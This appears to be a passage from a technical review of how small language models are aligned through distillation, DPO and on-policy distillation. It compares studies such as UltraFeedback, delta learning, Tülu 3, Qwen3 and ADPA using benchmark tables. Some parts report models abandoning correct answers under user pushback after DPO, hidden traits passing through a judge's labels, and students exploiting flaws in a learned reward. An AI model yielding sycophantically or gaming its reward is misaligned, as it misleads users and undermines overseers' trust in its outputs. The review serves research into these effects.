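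The comparison also favours aligning first for two reasons unrelated to the order of training. The model that Cha and Cho aligned first was 2.7 times as large as the other, and larger models may respond better to alignment. They had also made the target from that same model. A fairer test would align two models of the same size, one trained on a broad sample of text and the other on a narrow one. Cha and Cho acknowledge that their models are small, their reward is artificial and free of noise, and their only prompt is a single word. The toy problem does concern a missing behaviour, but a model with three components can't cover eight clusters however it is trained, so some of the loss comes from its size.

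Neither test included a benchmark like MMLU or GSM8K, so we can't tell whether a model aligned before distillation would know more than one distilled before alignment.

### Retained knowledge and rare behaviors

The two results are compatible because He and colleagues measured how much general knowledge and skill a model kept after alignment, while Cha and Cho measured how easily alignment could steer a model toward a chosen kind of output. A distilled model could keep its TriviaQA score and still be hard to teach an unusual tone or way of solving a problem, if it almost never produces one before alignment.

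The studies also mean different things by distillation. Cha and Cho's student learned only from text that a larger model had sampled, at a temperature that trims rare words, so it never saw what its teacher left out. In the experiments by He and colleagues and by Goyal and colleagues, the student read text from many sources and also saw the teacher's probabilities for the alternatives. The results with 16 attempts on GSM8K suggest that this kind of distillation can widen a model's range. He and colleagues gave their models up to 64 attempts at each maths problem after alignment, and the copy trained with Switch Distillation and the 7B teacher still did best on MATH-500. So distilling first didn't limit the model to a narrow set of answers, at least for correct solutions to maths problems.

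Zephyr is closer to Cha and Cho's case, because its reference model for DPO had learned from a larger model's text. But its preference pairs came from other models, so Zephyr could learn from good responses without having to produce them first. Cha and Cho didn't test this setup. Even in their off-policy version of DPO, which they ran only on the toy problem, the distilled model wrote the examples it learned from. Preference data from larger models avoids the sampling problem, though the student then trains on responses it might never have written.

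## Experiments with preference data made by larger models

DPO is direct training if the student wrote both responses in each pair and people chose the better one, but it is mostly distillation if a larger model wrote the better one. Many published recipes fall between the two, and researchers disagree about which part of the data produces the gains. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues concluded that small models gain at least as much from a strong model's answers as from its rankings. In 2025, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI matched the results of a leading recipe using answers from models no better, on average, than the student.

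### What can pass from the larger model

What the student can learn depends on who writes the prompts, who writes each response and who ranks the responses.

| Who writes the responses | Who ranks them | What a larger model can pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Student | People | Nothing at this stage |
| Student | Larger model | Its choice between two responses the student could already write |
| Several other models | Larger model | Its choices, and the text of any stronger models in the group |
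| Teacher and student | Larger model | Its choices, and the teacher's text |
| Teacher and student | Nobody, because the teacher's response always counts as better | The teacher's text, and any consistent difference between teacher and student |

Even when people rank the student's own samples, a larger model may have influenced the student earlier, through SFT. A reward model may also replace the human rankers. It can be much larger than the student, as Gemma 2's was, and still reflect human judgments if people labeled its training data.

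A larger model that only ranks the student's samples passes on very little information. Each choice is worth at most one bit, so 64,000 choices would fit in 8 kilobytes. These choices can turn a good method that the student uses one time in ten into its usual method, but they can't supply a fact that the student never writes. The student does pick up the judge's preferences, however. In the preference leakage experiments, a judge slightly favoured its student even when it had only ranked the training data. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that even hidden traits can pass through a judge's labels. Kim and Choi (2026) found in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that they can also pass through its scores, but detected no transfer from judges built on a different model from the student.

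Prompts determine which tasks the student model trains on. If a larger model writes thousands of maths questions, the student's training shifts towards maths, regardless of which model answers them.

In the last row of the table, the labels contain no judgment at all. Suppose model $C$ writes every preferred response and model $R$ writes every rejected one. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, point out that the reward that best explains such labels is $\ln(p_C/p_R)$, where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models give a response. Putting this reward into the known best solution of the RLHF objective gives

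$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $R$ is the student before training, then $p_R$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and at $\beta=1$ the solution is $p_C$, so DPO would turn the student into a copy of its teacher. At $\beta=0.1$ it would overshoot, and a response that the teacher is twice as likely to write as the student would get $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times its old weight. Real training stops far short of this solution but moves in the same direction, towards whatever distinguishes the teacher's responses from the student's, which may be better reasoning or just longer answers with more headings.

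### How UltraFeedback was built

Zephyr's preference data belongs in the third row. It comes from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which took 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets, including ShareGPT, UltraChat and FLAN, a large collection of language tasks. The prompts include every question in TruthfulQA, which explains how that test leaked into so many models' training.

For each prompt, UltraFeedback drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from Pythia-12B and Alpaca-7B to GPT-3.5 Turbo, Google's Bard and GPT-4. The pool included models of different sizes from the same family so that one family's style would appear in both good and bad answers.

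GPT-4 then graded all four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a reason for each grade. On 400 pairs sampled from UltraFeedback and three other sets of prompts, GPT-4 agreed with individual human annotators 59.7% of the time. Ties counted as a third option, so guessing would give 33%. The annotators agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time.

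If the four models answering each prompt were drawn at random, GPT-4 would have answered about 24% of prompts, and at least one of the three commercial models would have answered 58%. UltraFeedback therefore contains a good deal of text from models much stronger than Zephyr. GPT-4 both wrote and ranked some of the preferred responses Zephyr was trained on, so the leakage figure for ranking alone is probably a little low for Zephyr.

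Cui and colleagues also used the data in a way that gives the student much less text from larger models. They trained a reward model on GPT-4's grades and three outside preference datasets, then ran PPO on UltraLM-13B, which had already been trained on UltraChat and now wrote its own responses. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 80.7% to 86.3%, and its average on 11 tests of knowledge, reading and common sense rose from 63.3 to 64.3. TriviaQA rose by 1.7 points and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell by 1.5. Cui and colleagues call the overall gain marginal, and they didn't include a maths test. Still, the student could evidently learn from a larger model's judgments without losing much knowledge. In experiments by Feuer and colleagues, DPO on UltraFeedback's own pairs lowered knowledge scores by 1 to 2 points, but they trained different models, so the difference may have nothing to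 do with who wrote the responses.

### A strong model's answers or its rankings

To find the better use of a strong model, Sharma and colleagues separated the roles of teacher, critic (which ranks pairs of answers for DPO) and evaluator. They used about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT. In an early test, SFT on a tenth of the prompts gave Llama 7B most of the improvement it could get from SFT. They therefore used 10% of the prompts for SFT and 90% for preference training in the two-stage pipeline, and compared this with SFT on all the prompts.

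Each preference pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the student after SFT. Pairs usually contain two student samples, but the students did better when one answer came from the teacher, and Sharma and colleagues wanted to show AI feedback at its best. For that reason, they also used the same model, with the same instructions, as both critic and evaluator.

Preference training on GPT-4's rankings helped most student models a lot when GPT-3.5 had supplied the answers for SFT, but SFT on GPT-4's own answers worked at least as well. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the rankings, preference training added almost nothing. When Claude supplied both, Llama 7B did worse than it did with SFT alone.

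The information the student received helps explain why the gain vanished. As critic, GPT-4 presumably ranked its own answer above the small student's in most pairs, so both pipelines taught the student to write like GPT-4. With GPT-3.5 as teacher, GPT-4 supplied only choices, which couldn't make up for the missing GPT-4 text. Preference leakage may also have helped SFT here, since judges favour students trained on their text much more than they favour students trained on their rankings.

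Sharma and colleagues swapped preference data between Llama 7B and Mistral 7B to test whether poor samples explained Llama 7B's small gain from GPT-4's feedback. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates, with the reported uncertainty in brackets.

| Student | Pairs with Llama 7B's samples | Pairs with Mistral 7B's samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 (1.76) | 47.6 (1.76) |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 (1.64) | 71.1 (1.60) |

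Changing the samples moved each score by 2.6 points, barely more than the noise, while the two base models differed by more than 20 points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the base model matters more than the samples. However, if these pairs followed their usual design, GPT-3.5 wrote half the text, and that half changed little when the samples did, so this was a weak test of whether the student should generate its own data.

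They explain the success of SFT with a simulated bandit problem in which a model chooses one of 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of reward and the student's on the 40th. One copy of the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's actions. Another learns from 500,000 pairs of the student's own actions, ranked by an error-free judge. The second copy improves, but the first earns a higher average reward because the student's pairs rarely contain an action as good as the teacher's usual one.

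The result depends on that gap. If the student's samples included actions above the 80th percentile, preference training could overtake imitation, because it can concentrate on the best samples while imitation also copies the teacher's mediocre choices. This is the sampling problem Cha and Cho described. A lower $\beta$ would help in theory, but the model would exploit errors in the reward it had learned. The simulation also leaves out the teacher's answers, which were part of every real preference pair, so it fits ordinary AI feedback better than the experiment it is meant to explain.

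Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback. People find it easier to compare two good answers than to write one, whereas a language model can write an answer for less than it costs to read and compare two. Their experiment also measured only AlpacaEval win rates, which reflect which pipeline's answers GPT-4 or Claude prefers, not how much reasoning or knowledge either pipeline preserved.

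### Learning from weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a student can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than its own. They removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or better, then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the rest. SFT on the preferred answers lowered its MMLU score from 71.8 to 65.7 and its average over eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same answers, paired with worse ones, left MMLU at 72.0 and raised the average to 64.5. Zephyr's simpler variants showed a similar contrast on chat benchmarks, where SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers lowered scores and DPO raised them.

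An artificial test shows the difference. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. As the formula above predicts, the student had learned to add headings and went far past the number in either example.

The main experiment replaced the preference data of Tülu 3. Its developers had used answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters, with GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues instead had Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct write every preferred response and the 1.5B version write every rejected one, with no judge. The student in both cases was Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

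| Test | Student before DPO | Qwen 2.5 3B itself | After DPO on weak pairs | After DPO on Tülu 3's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.1 | 69.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.6 | 15.7 | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| DROP | 61.2 | 31.5 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 90.5 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| Average of 11 tests | 57.2 | 57.5 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

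The weak pairs did as well as the expensive ones, but the models that produced them were weaker than the student only on average. Qwen 2.5 3B solved twice as many MATH problems as the student, so the gain there could be ordinary distillation. PopQA is better evidence. The student's recall rose slightly, which distillation can hardly explain because Qwen answered only about half as many questions correctly as the student. On GSM8K, pairs from Llama 3.2 3B and 1B raised the student's score to 81.5, although the better of those two models scored only 75.7.

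So a student can train on text written by a model that knows much less, without losing its own knowledge. The only drop in the table is on HumanEval, and the score rose on a stricter version of that test.

Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Students improved as the quality gap between the two models' answers grew, until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale scored by GPT-4o. Improving the preferred answers helped little once they were as good as the student's own. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the student worse, perhaps because training then lowered the probability of rejected answers that were much better than the student's own.

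They explain the effect with a simple classifier. The student and its two teachers are vectors, and each one's accuracy depends on its angle to the correct vector. Preference training moves the student, on average, along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's. This difference points partly towards the correct vector even if both teachers are poor. The useful part of the signal is

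$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)$$

where $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student make with the correct vector. The signal grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student improves. The teachers' errors add noise, but in many dimensions these errors rarely line up with the student's own. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

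This seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues, but their students had seen only a few thousand SFT examples and could still learn much from a strong teacher's answers. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already trained on text by people and GPT-4o, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that this may have left less for further SFT to add. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the same pattern in a reasoning model, which got worse with more SFT on traces from Qwen3 32B but improved with DPO that paired those traces with poorer answers. Delta learning therefore removes the need for strong models in the preference stage, but the student had already been through distillation by then.

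Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found a similar result for reasoning traces. Their 8B student gained about as much on maths from a 7B model's traces paired with a 3B model's as from DeepSeek-R1 traces with checked answers. In another test, one 4B model wrote both traces, and the student's maths average rose from 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0 whether the preferred trace was right or wrong, even when a wrong answer was preferred to a right one. Lee and colleagues infer that the student learns mainly from the quality of the reasoning, but without a run on randomly ordered pairs, it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the ranking. They tested maths, science and programming, but not plain factual recall.

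### What else the student learns from the difference

If the student learns whatever separates two writers, it will learn their superficial differences too. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts from the preference data for OLMo-2 1B and regenerated the answers with two models. The table shows the average change in score after DPO, over four tests for OLMo-2 and seven for the other students. The tests covered maths, truthfulness and instruction-following for all the students, and also science and programming for all but OLMo-2.

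| Student | Answers from many models, with a judge | Qwen3 4B always preferred to Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B SFT | +4.80 | +0.46 |
| Qwen2 1.5B Instruct | +3.18 | +0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | +3.83 | +1.64 |
| Qwen1.5 4B Chat | +2.64 | −1.02 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | +1.14 | −2.99 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | +0.52 | −0.71 |
| Aya 23 8B | +1.77 | +0.76 |

Curci and colleagues tried four other pairs of writers on OLMo-2. One pair, Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, did slightly better (+0.67), and the other three lowered the score. The average change over all five pairs was −0.14. Some losses were large. For example, Qwen1.5 7B lost 9.3 points on the programming test MBPP with the Qwen3 4B and 0.6B pairs. With the judged data, instruction-following rose most for every student, and a few programming scores fell by 2 to 4 points.

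Curci and colleagues blame features that identify the writer. If the larger model shows some feature in a share $p_C$ of its answers and the smaller model in a share $p_R$, that feature alone predicts which answer is preferred with accuracy

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_C-p_R|$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of answers and the other in 40%, a student that looks only for bullet points will be right 70% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't help. When many models write the answers, the one that uses more bullet points is sometimes the better one and sometimes the worse, so the shortcut is less reliable. In the Qwen3 pairs, the preferred answer was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the judged data. During training, students learned to tell preferred from rejected answers far more accurately on data from a single pair of models, without improving on the tests.

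Taking the answers from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average for three of four students, but the results fell short of those from the judged data. So using answers from several models helps, and the judge probably does too.

Geng and colleagues found no such disadvantage on OLMo-2 7B, where their weak pairs matched the original preference data (averaging 55.0 against 54.8). Curci and colleagues tested a different pair of Qwen 2.5 models and a different student, so both results can be right. Delta learning works for some combinations, but developers can't yet tell in advance which ones. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another pairing that failed to improve a stronger student, in which a 7B search model's answers were preferred over those of its 3B version. On reasoning questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, the larger model had written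 the right one only about 66% of the time.

Blank and colleagues found a more worrying kind of transfer in OLMo 3 7B, where DPO made the model more likely to abandon right answers when challenged. The DPO data had 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3 32B's response was always preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's, 125,000 pairs from a pool of 23 models that GPT-4.1 judged, and 10,000 pairs of longer conversations. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions that all of them could answer, then objected to the right answer. The SFT model abandoned it 12% of the time and the DPO model 32%. The rate was 35% after training on the Qwen3 pairs alone and 0.6% after training on the same pairs with the preferences reversed. The judged pairs alone produced less than half of the increase from the full dataset.

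No example in the data showed a model abandoning a right answer under pressure. But Qwen3 32B does this more than 20 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and across 15 pairs of models that wrote the data, the ratio between the two models' rates predicted the student's rate well ($R^2=0.76$). SFT on the preferred answers alone transferred much less of this behavior. The student becomes less reliable for users who argue back, but this loss wouldn't show up in an ordinary MMLU score because the student still answers correctly the first time.

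### Adding the student's own answers

Most of the data in these experiments is off-policy, meaning that models other than the student wrote the answers. In *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute describes a mixture of off-policy and on-policy data. For each prompt, four models wrote answers, GPT-4o graded them on the same four qualities as in UltraFeedback, and the developers paired the best answer with a random worse one. The 8B model trained on 271,409 pairs. In one subset of 19,444 pairs, the student's SFT version wrote one answer and another model wrote the other.

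Adding such pairs gave a better average score than using only other models' answers. The tests covered knowledge and reasoning as well as chat, but the developers report only an average for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether knowledge scores in particular were better. "On-policy" here means only that the student wrote one of the two answers in each pair. When the other model's answer was preferred, the student learned from it just as it would from off-policy data.

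The choice of judge mattered little. When GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models judged the same 10,000 prompts and answers, the students' averages ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3, and their MMLU scores from 64.3 to 64.8. Even Llama 3.1 70B did nearly as well as GPT-4o, so the rankings probably contain little that is specific to the strongest judge.

*CroCo* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison in multilingual models. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on pairs of its own answers. When it trained on pairs written by aya, a 3B model, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often zero or slightly negative, though there was no catastrophic forgetting. The smaller gains could be partly due to aya being a weaker model. *CroCo* argues against this explanation because aya's answers had worked well for training aya itself, but answers that improve a 3B model can still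 do little for a 9B one.

### How to classify a recipe

The label "DPO" or "RLHF" doesn't settle whether a recipe is direct or distilled, but four questions usually do:

1. Who wrote the preferred responses? If a larger model wrote a substantial share of them, the alignment is distilled, and higher test scores may reflect knowledge or methods in its text.
2. If the student wrote both responses, who chose between them? With people, a checker or a reward model trained on human preferences, the alignment is direct. With a larger model it is distilled, but only judgments passed to the student, so any gain in factual recall must come mostly from what the student already knew.
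3. Did models no stronger than the student write the responses, with no larger model as judge? Then the preference stage is neither direct nor distilled in the usual sense. The writers' scores on each test matter here, because a model that is weaker on average may be much stronger at maths.
4. What came before? SFT on a larger model's text, or prompts from a larger model, can bring in knowledge that the preference stage then appears to have produced or preserved.

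By these questions, Zephyr is distilled at both stages. Tülu 3 8B is also mostly distilled, although some of its preference pairs include the student's own answers. Geng and colleagues' version of Tülu 3 follows distilled SFT with a preference stage that uses no larger teacher. UltraLM's PPO run is mixed, because the student wrote the responses but the reward model learned partly from GPT-4. A strictly direct recipe would need a student that had never trained on a larger model's text.

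## Experiments that train the same student from a teacher and from rewards

Alibaba's Qwen team compared a teacher with rewards directly by training copies of the same 8B model on each. The copy that learned from a teacher became better at maths with a tenth of the computing. But both copies had already learned from a teacher's text, and the experiment measured how much reasoning each method added, not how much ability alignment removed. Three other studies compared teacher-guided preference alignment with plain DPO, and also tested some maths or knowledge. The teacher's guidance raised chat scores in all three. It made little consistent difference to knowledge, and it slightly lowered maths scores in the study with the fairest baseline.

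### A score for every token

On-policy distillation has many variants. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from an American AI company, describes a simple one that repeats four steps:

1. The student answers a prompt, and the training program records the probability the student gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given to each of those tokens. It writes nothing, so a single pass over the text is enough.
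3. Each token gets a reward, which is the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely. The updated student then writes new answers.

In symbols, the reward for the token $y_t$ at position $t$ is

$$r_t=\log q(y_t\mid c_t)-\log p(y_t\mid c_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the prompt plus the answer so far, $q$ is the teacher's probability and $p$ is the student's. If the student gave a word 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, the reward is −2.3. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the reward is +1.4. Averaged over the tokens the student might choose, the reward equals $-\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q]$, so raising it lowers the reverse KL at each position.

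In one example, a 4B student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooked that ice melts. The student was penalized for the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning, but not for the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text.

The checker in ordinary reinforcement learning would have marked the whole answer wrong. That verdict carries at most one bit of information, whether the answer has 50 tokens or 5,000, and it doesn't show where the mistake was. SFT on a teacher's answers provides a target for every token, but only in contexts from the teacher's own answers. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) connects this to an older result about imitation. If a learner errs at a small rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's own path, its total error over $T$ steps can grow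 in proportion to $\epsilon T^2$ in the worst case, because one mistake leads to situations for which it has no examples. Asking the expert what to do on the learner's own path slows that growth, provided the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher may give misleading guidance once a student's answer has gone wrong. Thinking Machines calls its reward "unhackable", in the sense that a student can score well only by doing what the teacher would probably do. The student therefore can't exploit a flawed reward model, but it still learns the teacher's errors.

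A penalty on one token also gives the student little information about what to write instead. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the teacher strongly prefers the third. The student will usually write the first token and receive a penalty. The update raises the scores of the other two in proportion to the student's existing probabilities, so the second token's score rises nine times as much as the third's. This resembles the sampling problem that Cha and Cho described for RLHF. Comparing the teacher's and student's full distributions would fix this but take more compute. Thinking Machines instead trained its students on a teacher's text first, so that the teacher's preferred tokens were less rare.

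### Qwen3-8B with a teacher and with reinforcement learning

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes separate recipes for large and small models. The largest models went through four stages: SFT on long reasoning, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, training to answer with or without reasoning, and a final round of reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. Some rewards in the last stage came from a reward model trained on human preferences. Six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, skipped these stages. They had SFT on teachers' outputs, then on-policy distillation from a 32B or 235B teacher, so any human preferences they learned came through their teachers. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) applies the same two phases to small models that also accept images.

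To compare the recipes, the Qwen team took the 8B student after SFT and continued in two ways. These are the results, as Thinking Machines reproduces them from the Qwen report:

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teachers' outputs | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| The same SFT, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| The same SFT, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

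AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition maths problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of very hard science questions. The distilled copy leads by two problems on AIME'24. The Qwen team averaged 64 attempts at each problem, which reduces sampling noise, but 30 problems is still a small set. The tenfold difference in GPU hours is much harder to attribute to chance.

According to the Qwen report, distillation also raised the share of problems a student solved at least once in 64 attempts. So in this case, imitating a teacher didn't confine the student to a narrower set of solutions.

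Both methods raised both scores, so the table shows gains in reasoning but not how much of the base model's ability either copy lost. The reinforcement learning copy also wasn't directly trained in the strict sense, because it started from a student that had learned from teachers' text.

The 1,800 GPU hours also exclude training the teachers, such as the reinforcement learning that raised the 235B teacher's AIME'24 score from 70.1 to 85.1. Distillation saved about 16,000 GPU hours on the 8B student, and Alibaba could use its teachers for six students and also release them as products. A developer who had to train a teacher just for one small model might save no GPU hours overall.

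### Copying what reinforcement learning has found

Thinking Machines tried to reproduce the result with public data. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with SFT on 400,000 prompts answered by QwQ-32B, an earlier Alibaba reasoning model, which raised its AIME'24 score to 60%. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. Thinking Machines extrapolates that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much computing as on-policy distillation. The 30-fold figure includes the computing the teacher would use to write the extra answers.

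This confirms that the method works, but it's a weaker check on the comparison with reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines took the reinforcement learning figure from the Qwen report and didn't run its own version. It also used Qwen3-8B as the teacher, because it worked slightly better than the 32B model. Qwen3-8B is the finished model that Alibaba made from the same base, so the student was learning from a model of its own size that had already been distilled from much larger ones.

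A second experiment separates the two signals better. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on maths for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME'24 score in fewer than 10 steps. Thinking Machines estimates that this took 50 to 100 times less computing. The teacher had no advantage in size or pretraining, so the saving must come from the kind of training signal and from having a finished solution to copy. But the teacher had to be trained first, so the two runs together used slightly more computing than reinforcement learning alone.

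Thinking Machines explains this by arguing that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a strategy that works, while a student can learn the final strategy from a teacher without repeating the search. The company also trained a student on 5,120 of the student's own attempts at a single calculus problem, and the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME'24. One problem can't contain much new mathematics, so the student probably learned to make better use of abilities it already had.

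These maths experiments leave open whether the students lost anything else. Thinking Machines measured forgetting only in separate experiments on a company assistant.

### Three comparisons with DPO

Three studies are closer to the question of alignment because they trained small models on preferences and used DPO as a baseline. *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) trained a larger model on the preferences, then used it to guide the student. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained the student to imitate how strongly a teacher preferred some answers to others. *daDPO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added the teacher's probabilities to the DPO loss.

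| Study | Students and teachers | Preference pairs for the DPO baseline | Judges of chat quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Danube 0.5B and 1.8B with Mistral 7B; Llama 3.2 1B with Llama 3.1 8B; Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 13B | Public preference datasets | Two versions of GPT-4 |
| Gu and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B with 9B; Llama 3.2 3B with Llama 3.1 8B | The student's own answers; the teacher picks the best and worst | Llama 3.1 70B, and GPT-4 Turbo on MT-Bench |
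| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B with 7B | The teacher's answer over the student's | GPT-4o |

Only Gao and colleagues compare against a baseline trained without the study's teacher. The other two studies each compare two ways of using a teacher, because their baselines are also forms of distilled alignment.

### A teacher that learned the preferences first

Gao and colleagues began by observing that DPO helped very small models less. It raised Mistral 7B's MT-Bench score by 0.34 points but Danube 1.8B's by only 0.07, and it lowered Danube 0.5B's by 0.02. They call this an alignment tax, but MT-Bench mostly measures how well alignment worked, so the figures show weak alignment more than lost ability.

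Their method, advantage-guided distillation or ADPA, needs two versions of the teacher, one from before DPO and one from after. The student writes answers in advance, and training then increases the quantity

$$\sum_t\sum_z p(z\mid c_t)\,\log\frac{q_{\mathrm{DPO}}(z\mid c_t)}{q_{\mathrm{SFT}}(z\mid c_t)}$$

where $z$ runs over the possible next tokens, and $q_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ and $q_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ are the teacher's probabilities before and after DPO. A separate SFT term on the preferred responses is meant to preserve the student's basic skills.

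The ratio measures how much DPO changed the probability the teacher gives each word. If DPO raised a word's probability from 0.10 to 0.20, the log ratio is +0.69. If the teacher gave a correct fact a probability of 0.90 both before and after DPO, the log ratio is zero. In principle, this signal transfers the teacher's preferences and very little of its knowledge, so ADPA is unusually useful for separating the two. ADPA+, a stronger version, is less useful for this because its student first imitates the DPO teacher's full probabilities.

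Gao and colleagues tested reasoning and knowledge only for the Llama 3.2 1B student. These are its scores with DPO-MIX-7K, one of the two preference datasets:

| Training | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.29 | 34.38 | 6.82 | 42.00 |
| DPO | 3.40 | 34.38 | 6.59 | 42.70 |
| ADPA | 3.88 | 34.74 | 5.31 | 43.38 |
| ADPA+ | 4.02 | 34.60 | 5.16 | 43.03 |

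The teacher clearly improved chat quality. The judge, GPT-4, was neither the teacher nor closely related to it, so preference leakage is less of a worry here than with models trained on GPT-4's text. Knowledge scores barely changed, and most of the increase in the average comes from TruthfulQA. Without that test, the average is 42.2 before training, 42.2 after DPO and 42.5 after either form of distillation.

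Maths got worse with the teacher. Out of 1,319 GSM8K problems, the student solved 90 before preference training, 87 after DPO and 68 after ADPA+. With the other dataset, HelpSteer2, it solved 75 after DPO and 60 after ADPA+. The student could hardly do these problems in the first place, and each difference is small enough that chance might explain it. But both point the same way, and they come from the one study here whose DPO baseline didn't use its teacher. (The starting scores may contain a copying mistake, since the paper prints the same six for another model with a different MT-Bench score. The comparison with DPO doesn't depend on them.)

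MMLU scores varied more when the student was trained on HelpSteer2. The student scored 34.3 after DPO, 30.8 after SFT on the preferred responses and 30.0 after imitating the teacher's probabilities. ADPA+, which starts from that last model, raised the score to 35.2. A short round of preference training is unlikely to have restored that much academic knowledge, so much of the earlier drop probably came from a change in how the model handled the questions.

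Gao and colleagues also tested whether a denser signal helps. They used the two teachers to produce one reward per response, one reward per token, or, in ADPA, a value for every possible next token. They trained the first two versions with PPO. GPT-4 preferred the per-response version's answers to ADPA's in 27.7% of cases, and the per-token version's in 40.0%. This supports the argument for token-level feedback, though the switch from PPO to ADPA's more stable offline training may account for part of the improvement from per-token rewards to ADPA.

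ADPA worked almost as well when it applied the same signal to the dataset's rejected responses instead of the student's own, with a 49% win rate against ordinary ADPA. The win rate was about 31% when it used the preferred responses or the teacher's. The rejected responses may have worked better because they look more like what a small model writes.

### When the teacher's choices beat its probabilities

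In Gu and colleagues' preference-aligned distillation (PAD), each student wrote four answers to each prompt from UltraFeedback. The teacher scored the answers, and the student learned to match the teacher's probability for each of the 24 possible rankings. A slight preference therefore affects training less than a strong one, whereas DPO uses only the order of the answers.

Their baselines are as informative as the method. One of them, MiniLLM, is a form of on-policy distillation.

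| Training | Gemma 2 2B: Arena-Hard | Gemma 2 2B: GSM8K | Llama 3.2 3B: Arena-Hard | Llama 3.2 3B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 37.6 | 51.6 | 31.7 | 57.1 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 54.9 | 55.7 | 42.5 | 60.9 |
| MiniLLM | 55.8 | 55.3 | 42.2 | 60.4 |
| DPO on the teacher's choices | 57.4 | 57.1 | 44.7 | 61.6 |
| PAD | 60.0 | 59.3 | 46.7 | 62.2 |

No method lowered the student's GSM8K score. DPO, which trains on a single choice between two of the student's own answers, did slightly better than MiniLLM, which uses the teacher's probability for every token. The differences on GSM8K are close to the noise, but a more detailed training signal evidently doesn't guarantee a better student.

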